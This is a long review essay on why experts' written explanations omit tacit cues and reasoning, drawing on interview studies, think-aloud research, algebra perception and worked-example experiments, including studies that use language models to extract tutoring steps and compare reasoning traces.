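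The cause of the gains is also unclear. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier trials had changed the source of the content and the design of the instruction at the same time. A team that spends weeks interviewing experts may also produce clearer slides and better practice exercises. Learners might do better because the lesson is well organised, even if it contains few steps that an unaided expert would have missed.

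The method is also labor-intensive. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy analysis and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise captured. Expanding a large collection of expert solutions this way, for students or for training language models, would take a great deal of interviewing.

### Who explains why?

In *Tell Me Why!*, Lachner and Nückles (2016) asked mathematics researchers and schoolteachers to write an explanation of an extremum problem for students. Solving such a problem means finding the largest or smallest value a quantity can take. The researchers gave more of the reasons behind the steps, while the teachers mostly set out the steps themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if expertise made people unaware of their own reasoning, because the researchers should then have been worse at explaining why each step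 is there.

Lachner and Nückles call an explanation that only lists the steps product-oriented, and one that also gives the reasons for them process-oriented. Suppose a student has 40 metres of fence and wants to enclose the largest possible rectangle. If one side is x, the other is 20 − x, and the area is 20x − x². A product-oriented explanation would tell the student to differentiate, set 20 − 2x equal to zero and find x = 10. A process-oriented one would add that the area rises as x grows towards its best value and falls after it, so the slope must be zero at the top. It might also explain why the student should write the area in terms of x alone before differentiating.

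Their result counts against the broad claim that more knowledge leads to poorer explanations. People who knew more mathematics gave more reasons, which makes sense because a person has to know why a method works before they can write the reason down. Schoolteachers' greater knowledge of students did not lead them to include more of the reasoning.

Lachner and Nückles's study is weaker evidence against the blind spot in its strict sense, because they did not ask the writers to predict what students would find hard. It also does not directly contradict the surgical counts. A researcher can work out again from the mathematics why a slope is zero, whereas it is much easier to lose a detail noticed during a particular operation, such as when the surgeon sensed that the camera was meeting too much resistance. A written solution can therefore justify every line without explaining how its author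 knew which line to try.

The two groups' work habits, as well as their knowledge, could account for part of the difference in their explanations. Researchers spend their careers justifying claims to other mathematicians, while schoolteachers often have to prepare students to carry out a standard method in an exam.

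## Interviews and field studies: the cues experts use and do not write down

Omission counts show that surgeons leave out decisions, but they don't always show what the surgeons saw or felt that prompted those decisions. Interview researchers have focused on these cues, mostly in jobs where people must act quickly and mistakes can kill. Much of what they describe is situation assessment, in which an expert recognises the type of case and, with it, what is likely to happen next, what to watch and what to do.

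In the earlier problem, 1/x + 1/y = 1/6, a solver who recognises a near-product also expects the left side to factor once they add the constant. If it doesn't, they know they have made a mistake.

### Fire commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. They used an early form of the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes an expert back through one real incident several times.

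The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it to build a timeline, because people tell stories out of order, and to establish what the officer could see and knew at each moment. Next they asked about each decision point, meaning any moment when the officer could have done something else. If the officer could not think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. An interview generally took about two hours, and coding took another three to seven hours per incident.

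The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. At 127 of them (81%), the officers recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually worked, mostly within a minute. The officers rarely felt that they had made a decision. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the decision points. Nearly half of those comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had dealt with.

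When the usual action didn't fit, the commanders considered alternatives one at a time. In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The commander thought of the standard harness, which fastens at the front, but imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. A second standard device had the same problem. The commander then remembered the belts that clip firefighters to ladders and can be fastened from behind. Considering all three options took less than a minute. The belt was too big and the woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only later that a plain rope would have been better. A short report of the rescue could mention the belt but leave out the two rejected devices and why they were rejected.

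The interviews also brought out cues that a written procedure would leave vague. For example, the skill in following the instruction "leave if the roof is about to collapse" lies in knowing when that is. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the source. It didn't, so the fire had to be burning further inside. Firefighters on the roof then reported that one part felt spongy. The commander went up, agreed, and ordered everyone off.

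Klein and colleagues note that every roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, and that people learn the difference only by walking on both spongy and solid ones. A writer can therefore name a cue correctly and still leave the reader unable to recognise it. The smoke cue is easier to teach because the commander could say what should change and how soon.

All the officers had at least 12 years' experience. The study had no beginners to compare them with, so it can't show how much of this style of deciding comes from expertise and how much from time pressure.

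### Neonatal nurses

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), in *Critical Decision Method*, interviewed nurses who care for premature and seriously ill newborns. The nurses named 70 cues they had used to recognise infection and other illness, 25 of which did not appear in the medical research or training literature of the day.

The researchers also compared what the nurses said before and after detailed questioning. Feldon had written as if the interviewers pressed the nurses to be specific from the start, but withdrew that description in an *Erratum* (Feldon, 2007) because the interviewers at first gave no guidance about the kind of detail they wanted. The first accounts may therefore have been vague partly because nobody had asked for more. This does not affect the count of 25, which comes from comparing the nurses' cues with published texts.

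The 25 cues could still be unreliable signs of illness. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, reports that a separate sample of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. The cues are therefore unlikely to be one person's habits, but nurses could also agree because they share a false belief. A stronger test would compare how often each cue appears in babies who turn out to be ill and in babies who don't.

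Another study shows that a textbook can list the signs of a disease without explaining how to use them. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that can kill premature babies. Nursing texts included its common signs but often listed early and late signs together. Almost any early sign can have a harmless explanation, and most babies in intensive care show some early signs at some point.

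The nurses dealt with this by looking at combinations of signs. One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling abdomen, made them mildly suspicious, and they began to look for others. If they also saw signs of infection, such as a change in colour or more pauses in breathing, they usually called a doctor or senior nurse, who could have feeding stopped. If they saw a late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, they called the doctor immediately. They also read each sign against the baby's own history. Much of what the texts lacked was the order of the signs, the combinations that mattered and the action each combination called for.

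Militello found few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with one to three years in intensive care, and suggested that two years may be long enough to learn these strategies. With only five nurses in the second group, the study could easily have missed a difference. *From beginner to expert*, which used group interviews, personal histories and observation of critical care nurses, reports that nurses at different levels of skill notice and respond to different things. Either way, a cue missing from the textbooks may be one that all ordinary competent staff use, not just a few great experts.

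### Can people report their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no access to the causes of their behaviour and offer a plausible explanation instead. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all denied that it had mattered.

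Experts could also infer their cues from the outcome. A nurse who knows that a baby later developed an infection also knows which signs should have mattered, and may remember noticing them for that reason. The explanation might even come from the researcher. In one house fire, an officer sprayed what seemed to be the source, saw little effect, noticed that the house was very hot and strangely quiet, and ordered everyone out. Less than a minute later the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer put the decision down to a "sixth sense". It was Klein and colleagues who inferred, convincingly, that the cue had been the mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water.

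The interviewers accepted much of Nisbett and Wilson's point and treated the officers' accounts as indirect evidence of their thinking and a source of hypotheses. To avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear, they first asked questions that invited officers to describe rules and careful comparisons, and looked for other kinds of account only when those questions failed. An officer who wanted to please them would likely have claimed to weigh more options.

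The officers' claim that no alternative occurred to them is still hard to check. People can forget a few seconds of doubt, and 11 of the 32 incidents happened more than three years before the interview. Klein and colleagues also describe their analysis of the decision points as largely inferential, and they did not formally measure whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way.

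Later researchers dealt with some of these problems. In Militello's study of bowel disease, two people independently coded a fifth of the material. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.81 for the cues and about 0.50 for the nurses' actions. The nurses also had to describe a false alarm and a case they had missed or mistaken for something else, so the cues did not come only from successes.

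Militello's 2026 review cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. This is evidence that they did not make up their accounts on the spot, but someone who has settled on a wrong explanation can repeat it just as consistently. Militello and a colleague also developed a version of the interview in which the expert works through a simulated incident and then answers questions about it. The expert has less to remember, and the interviewer knows what information was available, though the expert could still invent the reasons they give.

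Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people can know what they were paying attention to, even if they don't know how it affected them. Interviews are therefore better evidence of which cues experts noticed than of how those cues affected their decisions. A fire commander who remembers dark smoke is reporting an observation that other witnesses might confirm. It is much harder to establish from memory whether the smoke led the commander to send a crew to the roof.

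### Cues on the page in algebra

Written mathematics has no smoke or spongy roofs, but readers do respond to how it looks. Here researchers can test for cues without asking anyone to remember them. Kirshner and Awtry (2004), in *Visual Salience of Algebraic Transformations*, compare pairs of rules such as these:

(x/y)(w/z) = (xw)/(yz)

(x − y) + (w − z) = (x + w) − (y + z)

The two equations have the same structure, but the first uses multiplication and division and the second uses addition and subtraction. The first looks natural because its neighbouring parts seem to slide together, while most readers have to work out the second. Kirshner and Awtry call this natural look visual salience. They admit that it is easy to recognise and hard to define, but name two features that contribute to it: the same elements appear on both sides of the equals sign, and the eye can regroup them as if a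 single object were moving.

Common mistakes seem to follow these patterns. Students often extend the correct rule (xy)² = x²y² to the false (x + y)² = x² + y², but they almost never turn x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y) into a matching false rule for x² + y². Kirshner and Awtry tested whether the visual response comes first or develops after long practice with the rules, using students who had not yet learned algebraic notation. They report that these beginners responded to the visual patterns straight away, independently of what the rules meant.

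A cue in algebra can prompt a wrong move as easily as a right one. An expert who correctly replaces (xy)² with x²y² in a solution has no reason to mention that the same move fails for a sum. The student sees an attractive pattern and an example of it working. A check with numbers would reveal the difference, since (3 + 4)² is 49 and 3² + 4² is 25, but a clean solution does not need that check.

Spacing is another cue. Mathematicians usually write a product such as xy with no space and put space around a plus sign, so the terms to be combined first are closer together. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, found that people judged equations less accurately when the spacing conflicted with the order of operations. In 2+3 × 4, for instance, the spacing can lead a reader to add first and get 20 instead of 14. Braithwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Non-formal Mechanisms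 in Mathematical Cognitive Development*, found that the influence of spacing grows with experience. Practised readers may therefore rely on spacing more than beginners do, even though they know it has no mathematical meaning.

In *Perceiving Precedence*, Bye, Chan and colleagues studied 837 American middle school students who solved six problems in an online game. The students made more order-of-operations mistakes when an expression began with an addition that they should have done after a multiplication. Their scores on a task of quickly spotting equivalent expressions predicted these mistakes better than their algebra knowledge or mathematics anxiety did. That task also takes some mathematical knowledge, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of perception, but it suggests that students can know the rule and still misread an expression.

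These cues are at least partly visible in a printed solution, but the author doesn't mention relying on them or warn the reader to distrust them sometimes.

### Inferring the steps from what experts did

If experts can't fully report their reasoning, a researcher could try to infer it from their behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They used an existing set of 700 mathematics tutoring conversations with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ends with a student's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. The researchers who built the set had asked expert tutors how they would have replied instead.

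Those researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned the results into three steps. The tutor works out what kind of error the student made, chooses a strategy and identifies its purpose. Cho and colleagues used these steps as the benchmark for what experts can put into words.

They then gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both the novice and expert replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. In one version it could write any number of steps, and in another it had to write exactly three. For comparison, they also had it write steps without seeing any conversations.

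In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of steps to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second study, people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read one set of steps, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. After exclusions, 456 people remained. The scores for their replies covered only usefulness and caring. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's for the same conversation, so a smaller gap means better replies from the novices.

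| Guidance | Model's gain over no guidance | Gap between experts and human novices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from conversations | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, any number | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The freely written steps from conversations did best in both studies. They beat the experts' own steps by about 0.25 points when the model wrote the replies and by 0.52 when novices did. Both differences were statistically significant. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model captured knowledge that experts have trouble putting into words.

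The separate scores support a narrower conclusion. Novices who read the model's steps scored 0.82 points higher on caring than those who read the experts' steps, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. In the first study, the model's replies gained 0.45 on caring and 0.17 on usefulness, and the usefulness gain was again not significant. One of the model's steps is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, advice that experts can surely put into words. About 60% of the replies from novices who read this step opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% from those who read the steps written without conversations.

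The format may have mattered too. In the experts' version, the reader chooses from long menus of error types, strategies and purposes, whereas the model's version gives eight direct instructions. When GPT-4o was given the same conversations but could write only three steps, its guidance was not significantly better than the experts' in either study, so access to expert behaviour was not enough on its own to produce the advantage.

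GPT-4o also wrote replies using general tips from two university teaching pages. Their overall scores were not significantly different from those of replies that used the steps drawn from conversations. The conversation-based steps did score higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the model had extracted something useful for mathematics tutoring beyond politeness. This is better evidence for the method than the comparison with the experts' steps, although it does not show that the experts couldn't have given the same advice themselves.

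All these scores come from a model acting as the grader. Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o against eight experienced human tutors, who rated 40 replies between them. The rank correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the grader was less reliable on the quality that matters more for learning. The main results held when a different company's model did the scoring, and largely held when two Claude models ran the whole process. A weaker, older Claude model could not extract helpful steps. No students took part, so the scores measure how good a reply looks rather than whether it helped a child understand the mistake. All the conversations came from one tutoring dataset.

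GPT-4o's steps also contain few of the cues that interview researchers look for. The steps include instructions to identify the mistake, clarify the concept and ask probing questions, but don't specify which features of a child's answer call for a question and which for an explanation. The experts' first step is closer to situation assessment, because the tutor has to consider whether the error was a guess, a careless slip or a misreading. GPT-4o did not have to rely on an expert's memory, but its steps are still a plausible explanation written after the event. Better replies show that the advice is useful, but not that the experts were following it.

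## Think-aloud recordings compared with written solutions

A think-aloud protocol is a transcript of what a person says while solving a problem, so unlike an interview, it doesn't rely on an expert's memory of what happened. The solver doesn't yet know which ideas will work, so the transcript can include attempts and doubts that they would later forget or leave out of a written solution. Before we trust it as a record of thinking, we need to know which thoughts people can put into words and whether talking changes how they solve the problem.

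### Which thoughts people can say aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out the standard theory of the think-aloud method. They argue that people can directly report only what they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory. Short-term memory has room for perhaps four familiar items, and people have to retrieve or infer everything else.

The theory has three levels of verbalisation. At Level 1, the thought is already in words, like the digits in mental arithmetic, and saying it aloud takes almost no extra effort. At Level 2, the person has to put something like a mental picture into words. This can slow them down, and some thoughts may go unspoken, but it shouldn't change what they do next. At Level 3, the person has to report something they would not otherwise have attended to, such as a reason for each move. Asking for only certain kinds of thought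 is also Level 3, because the person has to keep checking which ones qualify. This extra work can change how they solve the problem.

*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives typical fragments from someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". The speaker has multiplied 36 by 4 to get 144 and by 20 to get 720, which add up to 864. Someone explaining the calculation to a listener would have to say where each number came from and put the steps in a sensible order.

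Ericsson and Simon recommend a few warm-up tasks before recording because people, especially students, are so used to explaining themselves. They also warn that explaining pushes people towards orderly, rigorous methods that are easy to communicate. An expert asked to "explain your reasoning as you go" may therefore solve the problem more neatly than usual, and the result will be closer to a spoken worked solution than to a record of the search.

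### Does talking change the thinking?

The best test of whether thinking aloud changes how people solve problems is to compare people who think aloud with people who work in silence. Ericsson and Simon describe one such comparison, in which Newell and Simon compared seven people who searched aloud for proofs in logic with 64 others who worked on the same two problems silently. Both groups found proofs about as often, and they took much the same wrong turns about as often. This is useful evidence about false starts, although the groups worked at different places under different investigators, and only seven people thought aloud.

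In an experiment by Karpf with better-matched groups, 40 people thought aloud and 20 stayed silent while working out which feature distinguished the right letter from the wrong one in a series of pairs. The groups solved similar numbers of problems, but the people thinking aloud took about 50% longer.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was r = −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change their performance, as the theory predicts.

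Talking can hurt performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is close to zero. Some experiments have found that it hinders people on face recognition and on insight problems, which depend on a single unexpected idea. Ericsson (2002) discusses a related effect called verbal overshadowing, in which describing something in words interferes with a task such as recognising it later, and contrasts the procedures that produce it with the free expression of thoughts. That difference may explain many of the face-recognition results. The results on insight problems are more worrying here, because many competition problems also depend on one idea.

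Having to give reasons can change how people solve a problem. Gagné and Smith used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and then did better on a harder one. Wilder and Harvey found the same benefit when people only stated the reasons to themselves, so speaking aloud was not the cause. This improvement is useful for teaching, but it means that the recording no longer shows how people would have solved the puzzle without being asked for reasons.

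### Mathematicians and students on unfamiliar problems

In *Learning to think mathematically*, Schoenfeld (1992) used recordings to draw timelines of people working on mathematics problems. Each timeline divides a session into reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying.

A set of Schoenfeld's slides, *Learning to Think Mathematically*, describes two students looking for the triangle of largest area whose corners lie on a given circle. They guessed correctly that the triangle should be equilateral and started calculating its area. Twenty minutes later they were still calculating. When Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, they couldn't say.

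A written proof can be very short:

> Suppose a triangle ABC in the circle has unequal sides AC and BC. Keep A and B fixed and move C to the point on the circle farthest from the line AB. The base stays the same and the height grows, so the area grows. A triangle with two unequal sides is therefore never the largest, so the largest is equilateral.

The proof doesn't use the area of the equilateral triangle. A student who reads it will see a good method, but won't see the tempting calculation or any reason to give it up. The proof also doesn't explain what would make someone think of keeping two corners still. It is missing a step too, because it assumes without proof that a largest triangle exists.

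A mathematician's timeline for a difficult two-part problem looked very different. The mathematician spent more than half the time trying to understand the problem, and began to carry out a solution only when sure of the direction. Schoenfeld also marked each comment the mathematician made about how the work was going. After saying "Hmm. I don't know exactly where to start here," the mathematician analyzed the problem for two minutes. In another comment, the mathematician said that a particular technique would complete the solution, and then carried it out without trouble.

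The mathematician started with fewer of the necessary facts and procedures readily available than most of the students Schoenfeld recorded on the same problem, but solved it, while the vast majority of the students did not. Schoenfeld doesn't count the approaches the mathematician considered and dropped, but says there were enough possible wild goose chases "to keep an army of problem solvers busy".

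These two timelines are only illustrations, and they come from different problems. The students were also talking to each other, which is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud. But Schoenfeld had more than a hundred recordings of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it regardless of how it was going.

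After Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, the figure was below 20%. During the course, Schoenfeld walked around the class asking students what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. At first they had no answers, but by the end of the term they were discussing the questions among themselves. Schoenfeld asked these Level 3 questions to change the students' thinking.

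One pair recorded after the course made two bad starts, including eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation, before one of them said they should start again. They solved the problem soon afterwards. A written solution would probably contain only the last few minutes and leave out the decision to stop calculating that made them possible. Schoenfeld had no comparison group, so his figures can't show how much of the change came from the questions and how much from a term of practice on hard problems.

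The recordings also show how long each part took, which a written solution almost never does. Schoenfeld asked more than 200 high school students how long a typical homework problem should take if they understood the material, and the average answer was 2.2 minutes. They thought 11.7 minutes was a reasonable time to try before deciding that a problem was impossible. Schoenfeld blames these expectations on the short exercises that fill mathematics classes. Clean solutions may also make students expect to solve problems quickly, because a line that took an hour to find looks the same as one that took a few seconds.

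Twelve mathematicians who thought aloud while solving four problems showed similar control. They cycled through orientation, planning, executing and checking more than once. While planning, they imagined an approach, worked through it mentally and then accepted or rejected it, much as the fire commander at the overpass rejected two harnesses before using a belt. Ideas rejected this way might leave no trace on scratch paper, so an author who wanted to restore the false starts to a solution would need more than the old notes.

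### Ordinary people compared with language models

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared a much larger collection of spoken reasoning with reasoning traces from language models. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and obtained 1,346 think-aloud recordings on 30 problems. Ten were story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses. In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts, and the solver must explain why and suggest what to do. The researchers also collected one trace per problem from each of 15 models, 450 in all.

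Li and colleagues' results give some idea of which behaviours turn up in speech and how these relate to getting the answer right. We can't learn from them what experts leave out, because the participants were not experts and the problems were written so that nobody would need specialist knowledge.

OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 scored each transcript on 28 features of reasoning, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. Li and colleagues then adjusted the averages for length, because longer transcripts can contain more features.

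| Feature | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Picking out the relevant details | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Verification of steps or conclusions | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation of overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
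| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |

Most features were more common in the models' traces, including verification, which averaged 0.67 for models and 0.41 for people. Part of that gap arose because both groups checked more when they were right, and the models were right more often. The averages imply that roughly 80% of the models' answers were correct, compared with about 38% of the people's. Among incorrect attempts, people checked more than models.

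Checking may lead to correct answers, but someone who is completely lost also has little to check. Backtracking is even harder to interpret. It was slightly more common in people's incorrect attempts, but in models it was associated with correct ones. In a larger set of model traces, Li and colleagues found that it was associated with failure on problems with a set procedure. Solvers backtrack after running into trouble, so backtracking can be a sign of recovery or just of being stuck.

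People's remarks about themselves did not predict success either. Self-awareness was one of the few features more common in people than in models, and it was slightly more common when people were wrong. Some said they were bad at this kind of problem. Schoenfeld's mathematician also admitted to being stuck, but then analyzed the problem for two minutes. Counting such remarks without looking at what came next would not distinguish these cases.

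One pattern clearly resembled Schoenfeld's timelines. In the larger set, models most often began by building a solution straight away, but successful traces tended to begin by identifying the relevant details. On the 30 shared problems, people who succeeded at the diagnoses and case analyses also identified the relevant details early. On story problems, successful people and models both started reasoning forward at once, so starting quickly is a poor habit only when the method isn't obvious.

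Incorrect human transcripts tended to lose coherence, while incorrect model traces stayed almost as coherent as correct ones. Li and colleagues point out that this makes a model's failures harder to spot. A false start in speech may come with hesitation and confusion that help a listener tell where the reasoning went wrong.

The comparison has some weaknesses. One language model did all the scoring, and for problems without a checkable answer it compared responses with an answer written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This scoring could favour answers that read like a model's. The 15 models tested were small and mid-sized open ones, well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The people spoke and the models produced text, which may explain some of the differences.

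*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) applies Schoenfeld's categories, plus one for monitoring, to traces from DeepSeek-R1. All seven categories appear in the traces, which therefore resemble a think-aloud transcript more than a clean solution does. But a passage that reads like a check may not be able to catch a mistake. To test whether it can, researchers would have to insert an error before it.

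### Steps too fast to report

Li and colleagues note that people leave well-practised steps unsaid, so the recordings may omit some of their reasoning. Ericsson and Simon explain that recognising something familiar may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the intermediate stages never enter short-term memory, so people cannot report them. An adult who adds 3 and 4, for example, retrieves 7 without any intermediate steps to describe. Practice can also make longer procedures about ten times faster, but people can then no longer describe the intermediate results.

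Dansereau saw this in people doing mental multiplication. After practice, two of the faster participants said only the problem and the intermediate results aloud, and felt that trying to say everything got in the way.

Mathematical cues are especially likely to disappear this way. In the invented record for 1/x + 1/y = 1/6, the solver spelled out the cue for factoring. A practised solver thinking aloud might just say "factor it", so the recording would contain the decision but not the cue, much like the written solution. The question "What made you think of that?" could bring out the cue, but it is a Level 3 question, and the solver might make up a reason, as in an interview.

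This seems to conflict with Ericsson and Simon's later article, in which they report that experts have not automated their thinking and do talk about planning, evaluation and reasoning. But much of that evidence comes from tasks that challenge experts. For example, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong chess players to think aloud while choosing a move in positions from unfamiliar games. Experts may not deliberate in this way when a problem is routine for them.

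How useful a think-aloud recording is to a beginner therefore depends heavily on the problem. An expert working on a problem they find hard may voice many plans, doubts and abandoned attempts, but a beginner may not be able to follow the mathematics. On a beginner's exercise, the same expert may say little more than they would write.

Ericsson and Simon accept that think-aloud protocols are often incomplete, and recommend also analysing the task to work out the different routes a person could take to the answer. If a transcript skips part of a route, the researcher can then see that something is missing. The analysis can suggest which inference would fill the gap, but usually not which feature of the problem drew the expert's attention.

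## Classroom and laboratory experiments: how much detail learners need in a worked example

Experts leave out a lot. To find out whether their readers learn less as a result, researchers give learners different versions of the same lesson, such as full solutions, partial solutions or just the problems, and then test them. The best version depends heavily on what the learner already knows.

### Reading solutions instead of solving problems

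In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments on how students learn to rearrange equations. They suspected that beginners learn slowly from solving problem after problem because searching for a solution interferes with learning.

The first experiment compared Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at distinguishing similar-looking equations that need different methods. Sweller and Cooper took this as a sign that skill in algebra depends on a large stock of schemas. A schema is a remembered type of problem, along with the moves it usually needs. The solver who recognised a near-product in 1/x + 1/y = 1/6 was using a schema.

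The other four experiments tested worked examples. Students needed much less time to study an example than to solve the same kind of problem themselves, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, students who had studied examples took roughly half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper. Researchers call this advantage over unaided problem solving the worked-example effect.

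The students improved only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Suppose a student studies how to solve (x + a)/b = c by multiplying both sides by b and then subtracting a. The same steps solve (y + p)/q = r. But a student who carelessly applies them to x/b + a = c gets x = bc − a instead of x = b(c − a). The example showed an order that works without explaining why. Sweller and Cooper concluded that students may need considerable practice with a wider range of problems before they can extract general rules.

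### The working-memory explanation

Sweller's explanation starts from the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. A beginner with no suitable schema has to search for a solution, typically by comparing what they have with what they want, looking for a move that reduces the difference, and repeating. With an equation, they have to keep track of its current form, the form they want, the possible moves, and where to return if a move fails.

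Solving a problem by search can produce the right answer, but it leaves learners little capacity to notice what kind of problem it was and which move it called for. Matuschak, in notes on a 1988 paper by Sweller, points out that this is awkward for schools, which rely heavily on problem-solving practice. A worked example removes the search by showing each state of the problem and the move to the next, so the reader can concentrate on how the states and moves are connected.

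If memory capacity limits learning, people with less of it should gain the most from worked examples, but two earlier experiments reviewed by Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026) in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* did not find this. Learners may have made up for limited memory by writing things down, or the task may have been hard enough to overload everyone. Both experiments did find that examples gave the most help to people who had trouble switching quickly between tasks. That fits the idea that searching for a solution is demanding because the solver has to keep switching between the current state, the possible moves and the goal. The evidence that memory capacity itself is the problem is weaker.

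### How large is the effect?

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies, covering elementary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who used worked examples scored higher than about 68% of the comparison group. Examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

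The effects varied widely around the average. In a preliminary version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) found 185 effects ranging from −1.80 to 4.66, 41 of them negative. They estimated that about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between results rather than chance. None of the factors they tested, such as the students' school level or the topic, significantly explained those differences.

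Most of the studies in the preliminary version measured the percentage of correct answers, and only three of its 40 articles reported on students' errors. We therefore know much more about whether examples raise scores than about whether they help students avoid particular mistakes.

Critics have also argued that worked examples look good only because the comparison students had to solve problems without help. *The worked-example effect* tested this with Cognitive Tutor, a program that supports students as they solve problems. The study compared the standard program with a version that also contained worked examples with some steps missing. Students with the examples learned a comparable amount in less time in the first experiment, and they also learned more efficiently in the second. The main benefit of examples may therefore be speed when students already have good help.

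### How students fill in the missing reasons

Algebra examples usually show only the major steps, according to *The impact of algebra worked example presentations on student learning*. Students who learn from them must therefore be filling in some of the missing steps.

Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self-Explanations*, recorded eight students talking aloud as they studied three worked physics examples and solved 19 problems. Twelve of the problems resembled the examples, and the other seven came from the end of the chapter. None of the students had taken a college physics course. Before seeing the examples, they spent 8 to 29 hours working through parts of a standard textbook and had to answer questions about Newton's laws correctly.

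In one example, a block hangs from a string that is knotted to two others, and the reader has to find the forces in the strings. The solution uses the knot as "the body", the object whose forces the reader will add up, but doesn't include the reason. The knot works because all three strings pull on it and, since it stays still, their pulls must cancel, which gives the equations. A student who chose the block instead would find only the force in the string attached to it. The solution also lacks a reason for ruling out other forces on the knot and for the choice of axes.

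Chi and colleagues divided the students into the four who did best on the problems and the four who did worst.

| Average per student | Better solvers | Weaker solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the problems | 82% | 46% |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Reasons supplied for steps, per example | 15.5 | 2.75 |
| Remarks about not understanding, per example | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| Parts of Newton's laws stated before the examples, out of 12 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
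| New parts stated while studying the examples | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The better solvers said when a step applied, what followed from it, what it was for, or what an equation meant. Another example, about a block on a slope, tilted the axes to match the slope. One student explained that this was wise because only the block's weight would then have to be split into components.

The weaker solvers seldom noticed that anything was missing. When they commented on their own understanding, they mostly said that they understood. Three of the four better solvers indicated confusion at the line about the knot, but none of the weaker solvers did. When the better solvers noticed a difficulty, they offered an explanation about 85% of the time.

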